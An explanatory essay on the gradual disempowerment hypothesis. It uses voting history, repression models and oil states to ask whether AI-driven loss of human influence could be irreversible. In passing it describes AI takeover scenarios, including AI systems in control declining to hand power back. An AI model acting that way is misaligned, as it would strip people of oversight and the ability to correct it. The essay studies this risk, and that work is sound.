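# Democratic erosion as a model for gradual disempowerment by AI: what voter turnout, consumer choice and state capacity suggest about irreversibility

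## What is the claim about AI and lost human influence, and what would "irreversible" mean?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work and judgement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most research on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with people who use AI as a weapon, or with an AI system that abruptly turns against its makers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without either of these, and without any coordinated bid for power.

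Much of the argument rests on older ideas from political science and economics. One is that rulers look after ordinary people because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Another is that governments that live on oil money (rentier states) can more easily ignore their citizens. A third is that what consumers choose to buy determines what gets made. Each of these ideas has a long historical record behind it, which gives some idea of how easily people lose influence and how often they win it back.

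### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case in six steps:

1. Governments, economies and other large social systems serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way: what people do on purpose, such as voting, and the plain fact that the systems run on human labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thinking, both of these weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
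4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse. Money buys political influence, for instance, and political influence makes money.
6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems together, humans would probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

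People exert *explicit* influence on purpose, as when they help vote out a government. *Implicit* influence doesn't require intention. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and employed, whether or not they vote. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has yet seen a society without it.

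Explicit influence also depends on implicit influence, which is why claim 3 matters most to the argument. A shopper's choices count only if the shopper has money, and most people get theirs by working. A government that ignored an election result would face strikes, unpaid taxes and police officers who stay at home. If it no longer needed the workers, taxpayers or police, it could ignore the result more easily. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition pushes organisations to replace humans, because those that keep humans in roles where machines do better will lose out to those that don't. One firm or government therefore could not prevent the loss of influence through good intentions alone.

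It is unclear how far the condition in claim 3 has come true. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, September 2026) describes how, in many kinds of knowledge work, AI systems shorten the search for an answer, supply a plausible first solution and remove steps of diagnosis and revision that people used to do themselves. The effect on human control is harder to quantify. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, found no widely accepted measure of how much decision-making people have given up.

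Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer, but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs, because land, energy and food go to whoever or whatever can pay more for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, also counts relative disempowerment as a catastrophe if it lasts, because a large and prosperous population could still have lost any real say in where its civilisation is heading. Relative disempowerment is probably easier to recover from, since people would still have the health, education and spare time to try to regain power, which a hungry population may lack.

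Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence at the end of the process "effectively irreversible" and the resulting disempowerment "global and permanent", although permanence is not among the six claims. Their version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, keeps the phrase "effectively irreversible". They do not estimate the chance, per year or per century, that people would regain their influence.

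They give a reason for expecting the loss to last. Past governments have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But all of those societies still needed people to function, which gave people some influence over them, and a system that could not support basic human needs eventually collapsed. If machines do the work, that limit may disappear. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows or reverses them. Settling the dispute requires a clear definition of "irreversible", which has at least four meanings.

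### Four meanings of "irreversible"

People sometimes call a loss of influence irreversible when recovery is merely slow. Once the cause is gone, the influence starts to return by itself, but this takes decades. A country that closes its schools for a generation and then reopens them will have an educated electorate again about fifty years later. The loss is permanent for people who live and die in the meantime, but not for the country.

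With **hysteresis**, by contrast, the loss persists after its cause has gone, because recovery takes more than removing the cause. Battu's model shows how AI could lead to this. It tracks adaptive capacity, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the ability of workers and organisations to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of dealing with them. Exploration and experiment build this capacity, and pure routine erodes it. An AI system that provides finished answers leaves people with less exploring to do. The crucial assumption is that capacity builds on itself, so an hour of practice teaches more in a workplace that still has mentors, good habits and institutional memory than in one that has lost them.

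In Battu's numerical example, capacity settles at about 0.95 with no AI assistance. This settling point falls as AI use rises, reaching 0.5 when AI use is about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond that, capacity cannot settle anywhere above zero, so it keeps falling towards zero. If everyone then stops using the AI, capacity returns to 0.95 only if it is still above roughly 0.05. Below that threshold it continues to fall, even though every outside condition is the same as before the AI arrived. Battu calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment". Withdrawing the AI could not push capacity back over the threshold, but apprenticeships, protected practice and retraining could.

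These numbers are illustrative, not measured. In this example, a society has to lose about 95 per cent of its capacity before withdrawal stops working, but other numbers would move that threshold. The trap also depends on the assumption that capacity builds on itself. Battu notes that recovery would be smooth if rebuilding were easiest from a low base. An AI system that made people explore more, for example by asking for their own diagnosis before showing an answer, would raise capacity instead of lowering it.

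**Lock-in** means that leaving a path gets harder the longer one stays on it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) gave political scientists the standard account. Each step along a path makes the next step more attractive compared with switching, because people have invested in the path, learned its rules and arranged their affairs around one another's choices. Small or unplanned events early on can therefore have large consequences, and some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once begun. Exit always remains possible under lock-in, however difficult, and a society that is desperate or determined enough may manage it. Under hysteresis, leaving need not get harder over time, and rebuilding may stay equally difficult for a century without anyone doing it.

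In the strongest sense, an irreversible state is one that a process has zero chance of leaving once it enters. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state. Moon and Boudreaux define an end state for the loss of human agency in which one minimal decisive coalition settles everything. A coalition is decisive if its agreement settles a matter, and minimal if it needs every member to do so. This definition describes who holds power at a given moment but leaves open whether anyone could get out of that state. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to check in advance whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

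In mathematical models, too, whether a loss is permanent can depend on a value being exactly zero. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical study of dependence on AI, compares two versions of the same equations. In the strict version, once human capability reaches zero it stays there, no matter how much work people later delegate to machines. The other version adds a tiny term for residual learning, which lets capability recover from zero, but only if people also delegate less. The prediction therefore changes from permanent loss to possible but very slow recovery when one number changes from exactly zero to nearly zero, a difference no measurement could detect. The study offers this as little reassurance, and compares the situation to organisms that lose genes faster than occasional mutations restore them.

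Several of these meanings can hold at once. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux gave three reasons why a loss of agency might be permanent. AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, and they might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over, even if they got the chance. And removing AI from all the structures that included it would be costly and complicated. The missing skills are a case of hysteresis, and the cost of removal is lock-in. Only the refusal to hand back power comes close to a state with no exit, and even then the systems could still change course. The remedy for lost skills is training, and the remedy for costly removal is money and planning, but if there is no exit, only prevention helps.

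### A two-state model

A small calculation shows what kind of evidence could support a claim of irreversibility. Suppose that in any given year a society either has its influence intact or has lost it. A society with influence loses it with chance *p* per year. A society without influence regains it with chance *r* per year, the recovery rate. In the long run losses and recoveries must balance. If *x* is the share of time that influence is intact, then *xp* = (1 − *x*)*r*, which gives

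*x* = *r* / (*p* + *r*).

The average loss lasts 1/*r* years.

If *p* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.04, influence lasts 50 years on average before it is lost, and an average loss lasts 25 years, so influence is intact two thirds of the time. If *r* falls to 0.002 and *p* stays the same, an average loss lasts 500 years and influence is intact only 9 per cent of the time. If *r* = 0, lost influence never returns, and the long-run share is zero for any *p* above zero. The chance of losing influence is the same in all three cases, so whether losses are temporary or permanent depends entirely on *r*.

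An observer near the start of the process would have trouble telling which case applies. The table gives the percentage of societies with influence intact, assuming all of them start with it and *p* stays at 0.02.

| Years elapsed | *r* = 0.04 | *r* = 0.002 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 82 | 82 |
| 20 | 76 | 67 | 67 |
| 100 | 67 | 19 | 13 |
| 500 | 67 | 9 | 0 |

After ten years, all three look like much the same decline. After twenty, a world where losses last five centuries and one where they last forever still differ by less than one percentage point. A record of decline is evidence about *p*, but learning about *r* requires counting how many societies that lost influence got it back.

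Even that kind of evidence can hardly ever prove that a type of loss is irreversible, though a few clear recoveries are enough to refute the claim. If *r* were 0.04, a record covering 200 years of lost influence in total (say, twenty societies for ten years each) should contain about eight recoveries, and finding none would all but rule that value out. But if *r* were 0.002, the same record would have a two-in-three chance of containing no recoveries, which is also what it would show if *r* were zero.

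Political scientists have applied the same arithmetic to real regimes. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that in an average year 2.42 per cent of democracies became dictatorships and 2.06 per cent of dictatorships became democracies. If those rates held indefinitely, about 46 per cent of countries would be democratic at any time, and an average dictatorship would last about 49 years. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, used data from 1800 to 2018 and a scale with twenty-one levels of democracy. On that scale, a full autocracy took 84 years on average to reach the democratic half, a rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Neither figure is strictly a recovery rate, since many of these dictatorships had never been democracies, but they suggest that *r* for whole political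 regimes has been roughly one or two per cent a year. That is lower than the optimistic value in the table and several times higher than the pessimistic one.

The conclusions of the two studies also depend on assumptions about events that have not been observed. Przeworski and Limongi found that no democracy fell in 736 years of democracy in countries with incomes above $6,055 a head (in 1985 prices), and concluded that such democracies "could expect to last forever". But at the 95 per cent confidence level, that record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 0.4 per cent, which would mean an average life of about 250 years. Klimm instead gave every transition, including those never observed, a small positive probability. This is sensible, because an event that has not yet happened may still happen, but it means that Klimm's method could not have found a regime with no exit even if one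 existed.

A constant *r* can describe slow recovery or, when it is zero, a state with no exit. Hysteresis and lock-in require *r* to vary. Under hysteresis, *r* is close to zero if people only remove the cause of the loss, and larger if they also rebuild what they lost. Under lock-in, *r* shrinks over time. If it started at 0.04 and halved every ten years, it would never reach zero, but more than half of all societies that lost their influence would never regain it, because most recoveries would happen in the first two decades. So a case in which people won their influence back after five years is weak evidence about their chances after fifty.

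In these terms, Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI would both raise *p* and lower *r*, because states and economies would depend less on people. On their account, that dependence has made human influence hard to take away and has also eventually brought down bad systems. The many known cases of declining influence are evidence about *p*. Whether *r* would also fall depends on what ended past losses of influence, and in particular on whether rulers gave way because they needed people or for some other reason.

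## Why did rulers share power with ordinary people in the first place?

Elites who extend the vote give the new voters power to tax them. In Britain, an 1867 reform made working-class men the majority of voters in the towns, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product that year to almost 19 per cent in 1927. It is puzzling that ruling minorities across Europe agreed to such reforms, often without first losing a war or a revolution.

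Explanations differ on whether rulers shared power because they feared ordinary people or because they needed them as soldiers, taxpayers or workers. The argument for gradual disempowerment relies mostly on need, while the best-known economic theory is about fear. AI might not affect rulers' fear and their need in the same way.

### The vote as a promise that is hard to break

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson base their theory on the fact that people without votes still have some power, because they can strike, riot or revolt. This power peaks during a depression or after a lost war, when people are desperate and the government is weak, and fades when conditions improve.

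An elite that faces an angry crowd can offer to share its wealth, but the crowd has good reason to doubt the offer because the elite can stop paying once everyone has gone home. The vote is harder to take back, since it changes who sets taxes from then on. People can therefore gain lasting influence by demanding the vote while they are briefly strong. The elite agrees because it would lose even more in a successful revolt.

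The British prime minister Earl Grey gave almost exactly this reason when he introduced a reform bill in 1831. He told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting Reform Act of 1832 still left about 23 million people without a vote.

The theory also implies that the elite can avoid giving the poor the vote if the poor are organised enough to threaten revolt nearly all the time. The elite then has to keep paying them, which makes its promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its rulers responded with a welfare state and kept real power until 1919, while Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker, extended the vote earlier. The theory fits these three countries well,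 but it's easy to find a theory that fits so few cases.

### When revolt pays and when repression is cheaper

Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, turn the argument into a game between a rich elite and a poorer majority. Let θ (theta) be the elite's share of national income and μ (mu) the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, the citizens have 1 − θ of the original income between them. After a revolt they have everything that is left, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

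θ > μ.

The elite can carry on as before unless ordinary people would gain from a revolt. If they would, the elite can promise them redistribution, give them the vote or repress them. Repression costs the elite a fraction κ (kappa) of its income and, in the basic version of the model, always works. Under democracy, the elite pays whatever taxes the majority chooses.

Suppose that the elite is 10 per cent of the population, average income is 100, a revolt would destroy 45 per cent of the economy, and repression would cost the elite 45 per cent of its income. Taxes also do some damage, so suppose that a tax rate *t* wastes *t*²/2 of national income, which stops even a poor majority from taxing everything away. The majority's favourite tax rate is then *t* = (θ − 0.1)/0.9, and democracy costs the elite this fraction of its income:

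[*t*(θ − 0.1) + 0.1 × *t*²/2] / θ.

The table shows the results when citizens do not trust the elite's promises.

| Elite's share of income (θ) | Citizen's income if nothing changes | Citizen's income after revolt | Citizen's income in a democracy | Elite's loss in a democracy | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67 | 61 | 72 | 26% | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 56 | 61 | 65 | 38% | Extend the vote |
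| 0.6 | 44 | 61 | 60 | 49% | Repress |

In the middle row, revolt would raise a citizen's income from 56 to 61. The elite could prevent this by promising to redistribute as much as a democracy would, but only if citizens thought it at least 56 per cent likely to keep the promise. If they don't, the elite extends the vote, because democracy would cost it 38 per cent of its income and repression 45 per cent. In the bottom row, democracy would cost the elite more than repression, and it would not prevent a revolt, because citizens would still do slightly better by taking everything.

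In this model, democracy appears only at intermediate levels of inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Singapore, where inequality has been fairly low, has seen little pressure for democracy, and why elites in El Salvador and apartheid South Africa held on to power by force for so long.

The example probably makes democracy look too attractive to the elite, because it covers only one period. Acemoglu's lecture notes, *Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019), work through a long-run version in which the elite would pay taxes every year under democracy but would have to repress only when revolt threatens. If revolt threatens one year in ten and the elite discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, then in the middle row it would prefer repression to democracy even if each bout of repression cost two and a half years' income.

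The model may also overstate how much elites lose under democracy. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality. If elites and citizens knew this, elites would have less reason to resist democracy, but citizens would also have less reason to accept the vote instead of revolting.

Elites don't always look for the smallest concession that would work. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Democratization or repression?*, point out that when citizens are unsure how strong the regime is, a small concession can look like weakness and encourage them to demand more, so the regime may do better to offer full democracy or nothing. They suggest that this is why the Argentine elite accepted full democratisation in 1912 instead of trying to satisfy only the middle class.

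### What automation does in the model

Automation could raise θ by reducing the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. That would increase the motive to revolt. Revolt raises a citizen's income by 10 per cent when θ is 0.5 and by almost 40 per cent when θ is 0.6. If nothing else changed, automation would make elites more afraid of the public.

But a revolt's chance of success would probably change too. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses a version of the model in which a revolt can fail, so people revolt only if the gain multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect. If automation made the gain from a successful revolt four times as large but cut the chance of success from 40 to 5 per cent, the expected gain would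 fall by half.

The cost of repression matters even more. If it fell from 45 to 10 per cent of the elite's income in the middle row of the table, the elite would repress instead of extending the vote, even with inequality unchanged. It may not even offer money. If citizens thought the elite 75 per cent likely to keep a promise, a tax of 22 per cent would be enough to prevent a revolt, but it would cost the elite about 14 per cent of its income on average, more than repression would.

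In the model, rising inequality alone has a less certain effect, because it makes citizens more eager to revolt and elites more eager to stop them. Which side prevails depends on how well repression works and what it costs. Under this model, automation would therefore end power-sharing mainly by making repression cheaper. If repression stayed expensive and unreliable, mass unemployment might lead to concessions or revolution instead.

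Repression is difficult partly because it depends on people who may refuse to carry it out. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu tried to use the army against protesters, but the army changed sides and only the secret police stayed loyal. Six months earlier, Chinese soldiers had obeyed orders at Tiananmen Square. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments must avoid antagonising their security forces too much, or harming the part of the population that the forces come from. Automated forces would remove that limit. On this account, how many soldiers and police officers a ruler still needs matters more than how many jobs AI takes over.

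Elites might also try to change what people want. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a theoretical study, models an elite that needs majority approval and can pay to shift public opinion. This elite benefits from a divided public, because it can then change the majority by persuading only a few people. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public sooner. Competition between elites can reverse this effect, since each may prefer a united public that its rivals would find hard to sway.

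In the model, a dictatorship ends when a crisis makes revolt a real threat and repression costs too much. If repression always works and is always cheaper than democracy, this never happens, and the recovery rate is exactly zero. Even one failure of repression every few centuries would keep the rate above zero.

### Did rulers really fear revolt?

Reforms tended to come at moments of unrest. Riots in Hyde Park preceded the British reform of 1867. Swedish conservatives accepted reform in 1918 after an economic crisis, mass protests and the revolution in Russia. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

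Timing alone is weak evidence, because a country in crisis may reform for many reasons. Aidt and Jensen tried to avoid this problem by studying revolutions in other countries, which can inspire local rebels and frighten local rulers even if nothing has changed at home. Using data on European countries from 1820 to 1938, they found that one extra revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform.

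Countries that were about to reform anyway may also have happened to be near revolutions. Aidt and Jensen calculated that such hidden differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as everything they measured, including income, education and war, to explain the whole result. This is probably the best statistical evidence for the theory. It shows that fear contributed to reform, but doesn't show that fear was necessary.

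Aidt and Franck found that political violence affected the 1831 general election, which was essential to the success of the 1832 reform. But when members of Parliament voted on the bill, violence did not influence them, while peaceful meetings, demonstrations and petitions did. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, another study of the vote by Aidt and Franck, found some sign that popular support for the reform mattered, and only limited evidence that economic modernisation explained it. Perhaps riots put reform on the agenda and organised movements then got it through Parliament.

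Changing ideas about justice may also have played a part. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that new attitudes mostly explain why British women got the vote, since the suffragettes never seriously threatened a revolution. They doubt that ideas explain why poor men got it. Enlightenment writings had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet German and Swedish elites resisted for about another hundred years. This is a good argument that ideas didn't trigger reform, but they may still have determined what people demanded in a crisis, such as whether a hungry crowd asked for the vote or for cheaper bread.

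*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a literature review on automation and democracy, concludes that fear of revolt was probably not the main cause of modern democracy. Its main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. However, gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat a population poses to its rulers. The unrest that frightened European elites consisted largely of strikes, crowds and, in Germany in 1918, mutinous army units. Aidt and Jensen's measure is closer to the threat the theory describes.

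### Were people needed as well as feared?

Several other theories say that elites gained something from sharing power, and in one of them it was soldiers. Von Knebel cites Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) for the claim that rulers found it easier to raise mass armies if they also extended political rights, and Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) for the reason. A ruler who asks people to risk their lives has to offer something in return, but a promise to reward them after the war, when the ruler no longer needs them, is hard to believe. Giving them the vote makes such a promise credible, as it does in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

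Many European suffrage laws date from around major wars, and Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war triggered reform. But wars cause unrest and also create a need for soldiers, so the timing fits both theories. Sweden stayed out of the First World War, but its elite still gave way in 1918, which suggests that fear of unrest was enough there.

A related theory, from the sociologist Charles Tilly, is that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men that war required, and granted rights in the process. The political scientist Margaret Levi added that collecting taxes is much cheaper when most people pay more or less willingly, which gives rulers a reason to offer something in exchange. If so, rulers with another source of income, such as oil, should concede less.

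Factory owners may also have wanted educated workers. Galor and Moav (2008), whom Acemoglu cites in the lecture notes, suggest that elites extended the vote as part of a profitable investment in people's skills. Von Knebel objects that schooling takes decades to pay off and benefits all employers a little, so no single factory owner has much reason to give up power for it. The order of events in Britain also makes it seem more likely that the vote brought schools than the reverse. About 40 per cent of ten-year-olds were in school in 1870, three years after the second large extension of the vote, and all of them were by 1900.

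Finally, elites may have extended the vote because of conflicts among themselves. One view is that politicians hoped new voters would be grateful to them. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a reform more radical than the Liberal one he had helped to defeat a year earlier. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the reform added 145 per cent to the electorate in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue instead that when few people can vote, politicians buy support with favours for small groups. Much of the elite loses out, and may prefer a larger electorate that is harder to buy. A third view is that newly rich people outside the ruling circle pushed for democracy to stop the government from seizing their property.

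AI would affect these mechanisms differently. It could directly reduce the need for soldiers, workers and taxes on wages. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Conflict within the elite doesn't depend on people's work in the same way. Rival owners of AI systems might still want elections, or at least courts and a parliament, to protect themselves from one another. But such arrangements might exclude everyone else, as parliaments of landowners did for centuries.

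Von Knebel finds reasons for concern under nearly every heading, with a few exceptions. Cheap autonomous weapons might reach citizens as well as governments, which would make revolt more threatening again but would also arm terrorists. Governments may still need taxes to pay for wars. The supply of skilled people still limits AI development, though a country could educate a few thousand engineers without educating everyone.

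### A valley between industry and automation?

Some people conclude from theories like these that democracy flourishes only in the period between industrialisation and full automation. Before industrialisation, elites lived off large estates, which a popular government could easily divide up. Industry brought people together in cities, where they could organise. It also moved wealth into factories, which are harder to divide and whose owners can threaten to build elsewhere. On this view, once the economy is fully automated, strikes and refusals to serve in the army no longer work, most people live on welfare payments or investments, and elites have more to lose from redistribution and less to gain from it.

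Supporters of this view also point out that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Greek city-states had something close to democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it.

How much this proves depends on which past cases we compare democracy with. Democracy is rare among all the states in history, but we could also ask how often a social trend that has lasted two centuries goes on to last much longer. Witch-hunting in early modern Europe rose and vanished within about two hundred years, while Christianity, Islam and states themselves still exist. These few examples don't give a probability. Without a systematic count, it would be rash to put the chance of a lasting decline in democracy at, say, 80 per cent based on history alone.

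Need alone does not explain why rulers shared power. For most of those five thousand years, rulers depended completely on peasants, who grew nearly all the food and paid much of the tax but had almost no say. To gain influence, people also had to be able to withhold their work or threaten their rulers together, which was difficult for farmers in scattered villages. So if AI made it much harder for people to organise, they might lose influence even while their work remained valuable.

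### Creating democracy and keeping it alive

The theory about the franchise assumes that elites cannot take back the vote once they grant it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, drop this assumption and let elites mount coups. Coups are most tempting in a recession, when elites have less income to lose. The majority can try to prevent one by cutting taxes on the rich, but it has the same credibility problem that elites had before they extended the vote, because the rich know that taxes will rise again once the danger has passed.

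In a fairly equal society, taxes under democracy are too low to make a coup worthwhile for the elite, so democracy lasts. High inequality helps to create democracy by making revolt attractive to the poor, but it also gives the elite more to gain from a coup. In a very unequal society, even cutting the tax rate to zero during a recession may not be enough to prevent one. The country then switches back and forth between democracy and dictatorship, as Argentina did. Its elite accepted democracy in 1912, coups overthrew it in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and it returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

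Argentina also shows that a country can lose democracy repeatedly and still regain it. In the model, democracy returns because each new recession revives the threat of revolt. The recovery rate therefore depends on the same fear of revolt that led rulers to grant the vote. If AI removed that fear, a single successful coup could end democracy permanently.

Democracy may also survive because it works better. Von Knebel cites evidence that income per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country democratises, and that democracies have tended to win their wars. Central planners in the Soviet Union could not process enough information to run an economy well, a weakness that AI might correct. Some of the evidence is shaky, however. One study of 132 countries found autocracies less innovative, but others found no link. Democracies may win wars partly because they are careful about which ones they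 start. There have also been too few wars and crises to separate the effect of democracy from other differences between countries.

In the best-known work on how income affects democratic survival, Przeworski and Limongi argued that economic growth helps existing democracies last but does not by itself turn dictatorships into democracies. The transition rates in their data suggest that democracies with incomes below $1,000 a head lasted only about eight years on average, while none of the richest democracies fell.

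Later researchers have challenged both parts of this claim. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, extended the data back to the nineteenth century and found that higher income also made countries more likely to become democratic. Data that start in 1950 miss much of this effect, because many rich countries had democratised by then. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, compared each country with its own past and found no effect of income on democracy. They suggest that events centuries ago set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy.

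Boese and colleagues (2021), whom von Knebel cites, divide democratic survival into two stages, first avoiding a slide towards autocracy and then avoiding breakdown once a slide has begun. Richer democracies are less likely to start sliding, but wealth gives them no further protection after that. Only about a fifth of democracies that start to slide avoid breakdown.

Rapid growth from AI should make democracies safer if wealth itself protects democracy, but these studies cannot show whether it does. In nearly all the rich democracies they cover, most adults earned their living by working, so the data cannot separate the effect of high national income from the effect of an economy that depends on its citizens' work. The Gulf monarchies are rich without depending much on their citizens' work, and they have stayed autocratic.

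## What happens when a state stops needing its citizens' taxes or soldiers?

Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied largely on money from merchants, who expected a say in return. In 1938 Kuwaiti merchants won an elected assembly, but the ruler dissolved it within months. Oil then made the merchants' money unnecessary. The political scientist Jill Crystal, cited in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), found that oil made both governments less accountable to the merchants. This was relative disempowerment on a small scale, since most of the merchant families stayed rich.

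Oil states are probably the closest historical equivalent to a state funded by AI. Democracies that ended conscription are another test case, because they stopped needing most of their citizens as soldiers.

### How oil money frees a government

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out the theory of the rentier state in a 1987 book. A rent here is income far above the cost of production. Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that receives rents directly from foreigners and where "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while everyone else just helps to distribute or spend it. Luciani contrasted states that hand out money they receive from abroad with states that must tax their own economies, and argued that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say.

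A government with oil money can avoid sharing power in three main ways. It can keep taxes low, so that people care less about how it spends the money. It can buy loyalty with jobs, subsidies and public services. Or it can pay for more soldiers, police and spies. Some scholars add that it can prevent independent groups, such as business associations, from forming.

If low taxes are the main threat to democracy, a government that grew rich from AI could protect democracy by continuing to tax its citizens, but this would help much less if the main threat is repression.

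Oil money doesn't make a ruler safe, however. The Shah of Iran spent much of his on the military, but a revolution still overthrew him in 1979. A few months earlier, strikes by oil workers, a tiny part of the population, had cut off most of his income.

### Does oil keep autocracies in power?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and each country's score five years earlier. Relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the idea that human labour matters, because farming employs many more people than oil does for the same export revenue.

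The evidence on mechanisms was weaker. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, its apparent effect should shrink once the calculation includes taxes. The effect shrank by 17 per cent with taxes included, 7 per cent with government spending and 6 per cent with military spending. Even added together, these reductions leave more than two thirds of the effect unexplained, although the measures were crude. The link between taxes and democracy also vanished after two or three years, which led Ross to conclude that people react to tax rises right away or not at all.

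A more basic problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. When Ross controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent. He reported in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies covered too few years and had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They collected data going back to 1800 and looked at what happened within each country as its income from oil or minerals changed. Of 53 countries that relied on such income, only eight fitted the theory that it harms democracy. In 19 others, more resource income went with more democracy, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern.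 They also found no general harm to democracy when they used statistical models.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that two centuries was too long a period to study. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil per head. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, this raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it could not have done so on a large scale before the 1970s.

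The table shows Andersen and Ross's calculations of the annual percentage chance of a transition to democracy. They define oil income as the value of a country's oil and gas production per head, in 2007 dollars.

| Oil income per head | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 1.67 | 3.70 |
| Over $100 | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| Up to $500 | 1.66 | 3.51 |
| Over $500 | 1.90 | 0.74 |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to the rate at which countries became democratic. Afterwards, that rate doubled in countries with little oil but hardly changed in the broader group of oil producers. Most of these producers therefore missed a wave of democratisation that reached many other countries, rather than becoming more resistant to democracy than before. The rate clearly fell only among the biggest producers.

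At the later rates, autocracies below the $500 line would last 28 years on average, and those above it 135 years. Like the earlier figures for whole regimes, these aren't strictly recovery rates, but they suggest that oil money can make an autocracy last several times as long. The rates are also well above zero, though the lowest, 0.74 per cent a year, is very uncertain because it amounts to only about three transitions if about twenty autocracies were above the $500 line throughout the period.

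Andersen and Ross also repeated Haber and Menaldo's statistical tests but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Oil appeared harmful in the later period, even when they compared each country with itself. They criticised Haber and Menaldo for studying oil states without a comparison group, since those states may have become more democratic and still fallen behind other countries. This is a good objection to the count of 53 countries but not to all of the 2011 study, which also compared oil states with their neighbours. When Andersen and Ross reran that comparison, they found a significant shift against democracy after 1980 in three of four tests.

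They admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. The Cold War ended in the same period, and democracy spread quickly in Latin America and eastern Europe but hardly at all in the Middle East, where much of the oil is. Their models account for regional trends, but may not do so fully. Oil also explained only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy within the affected countries, so it was far from the main influence on their politics.

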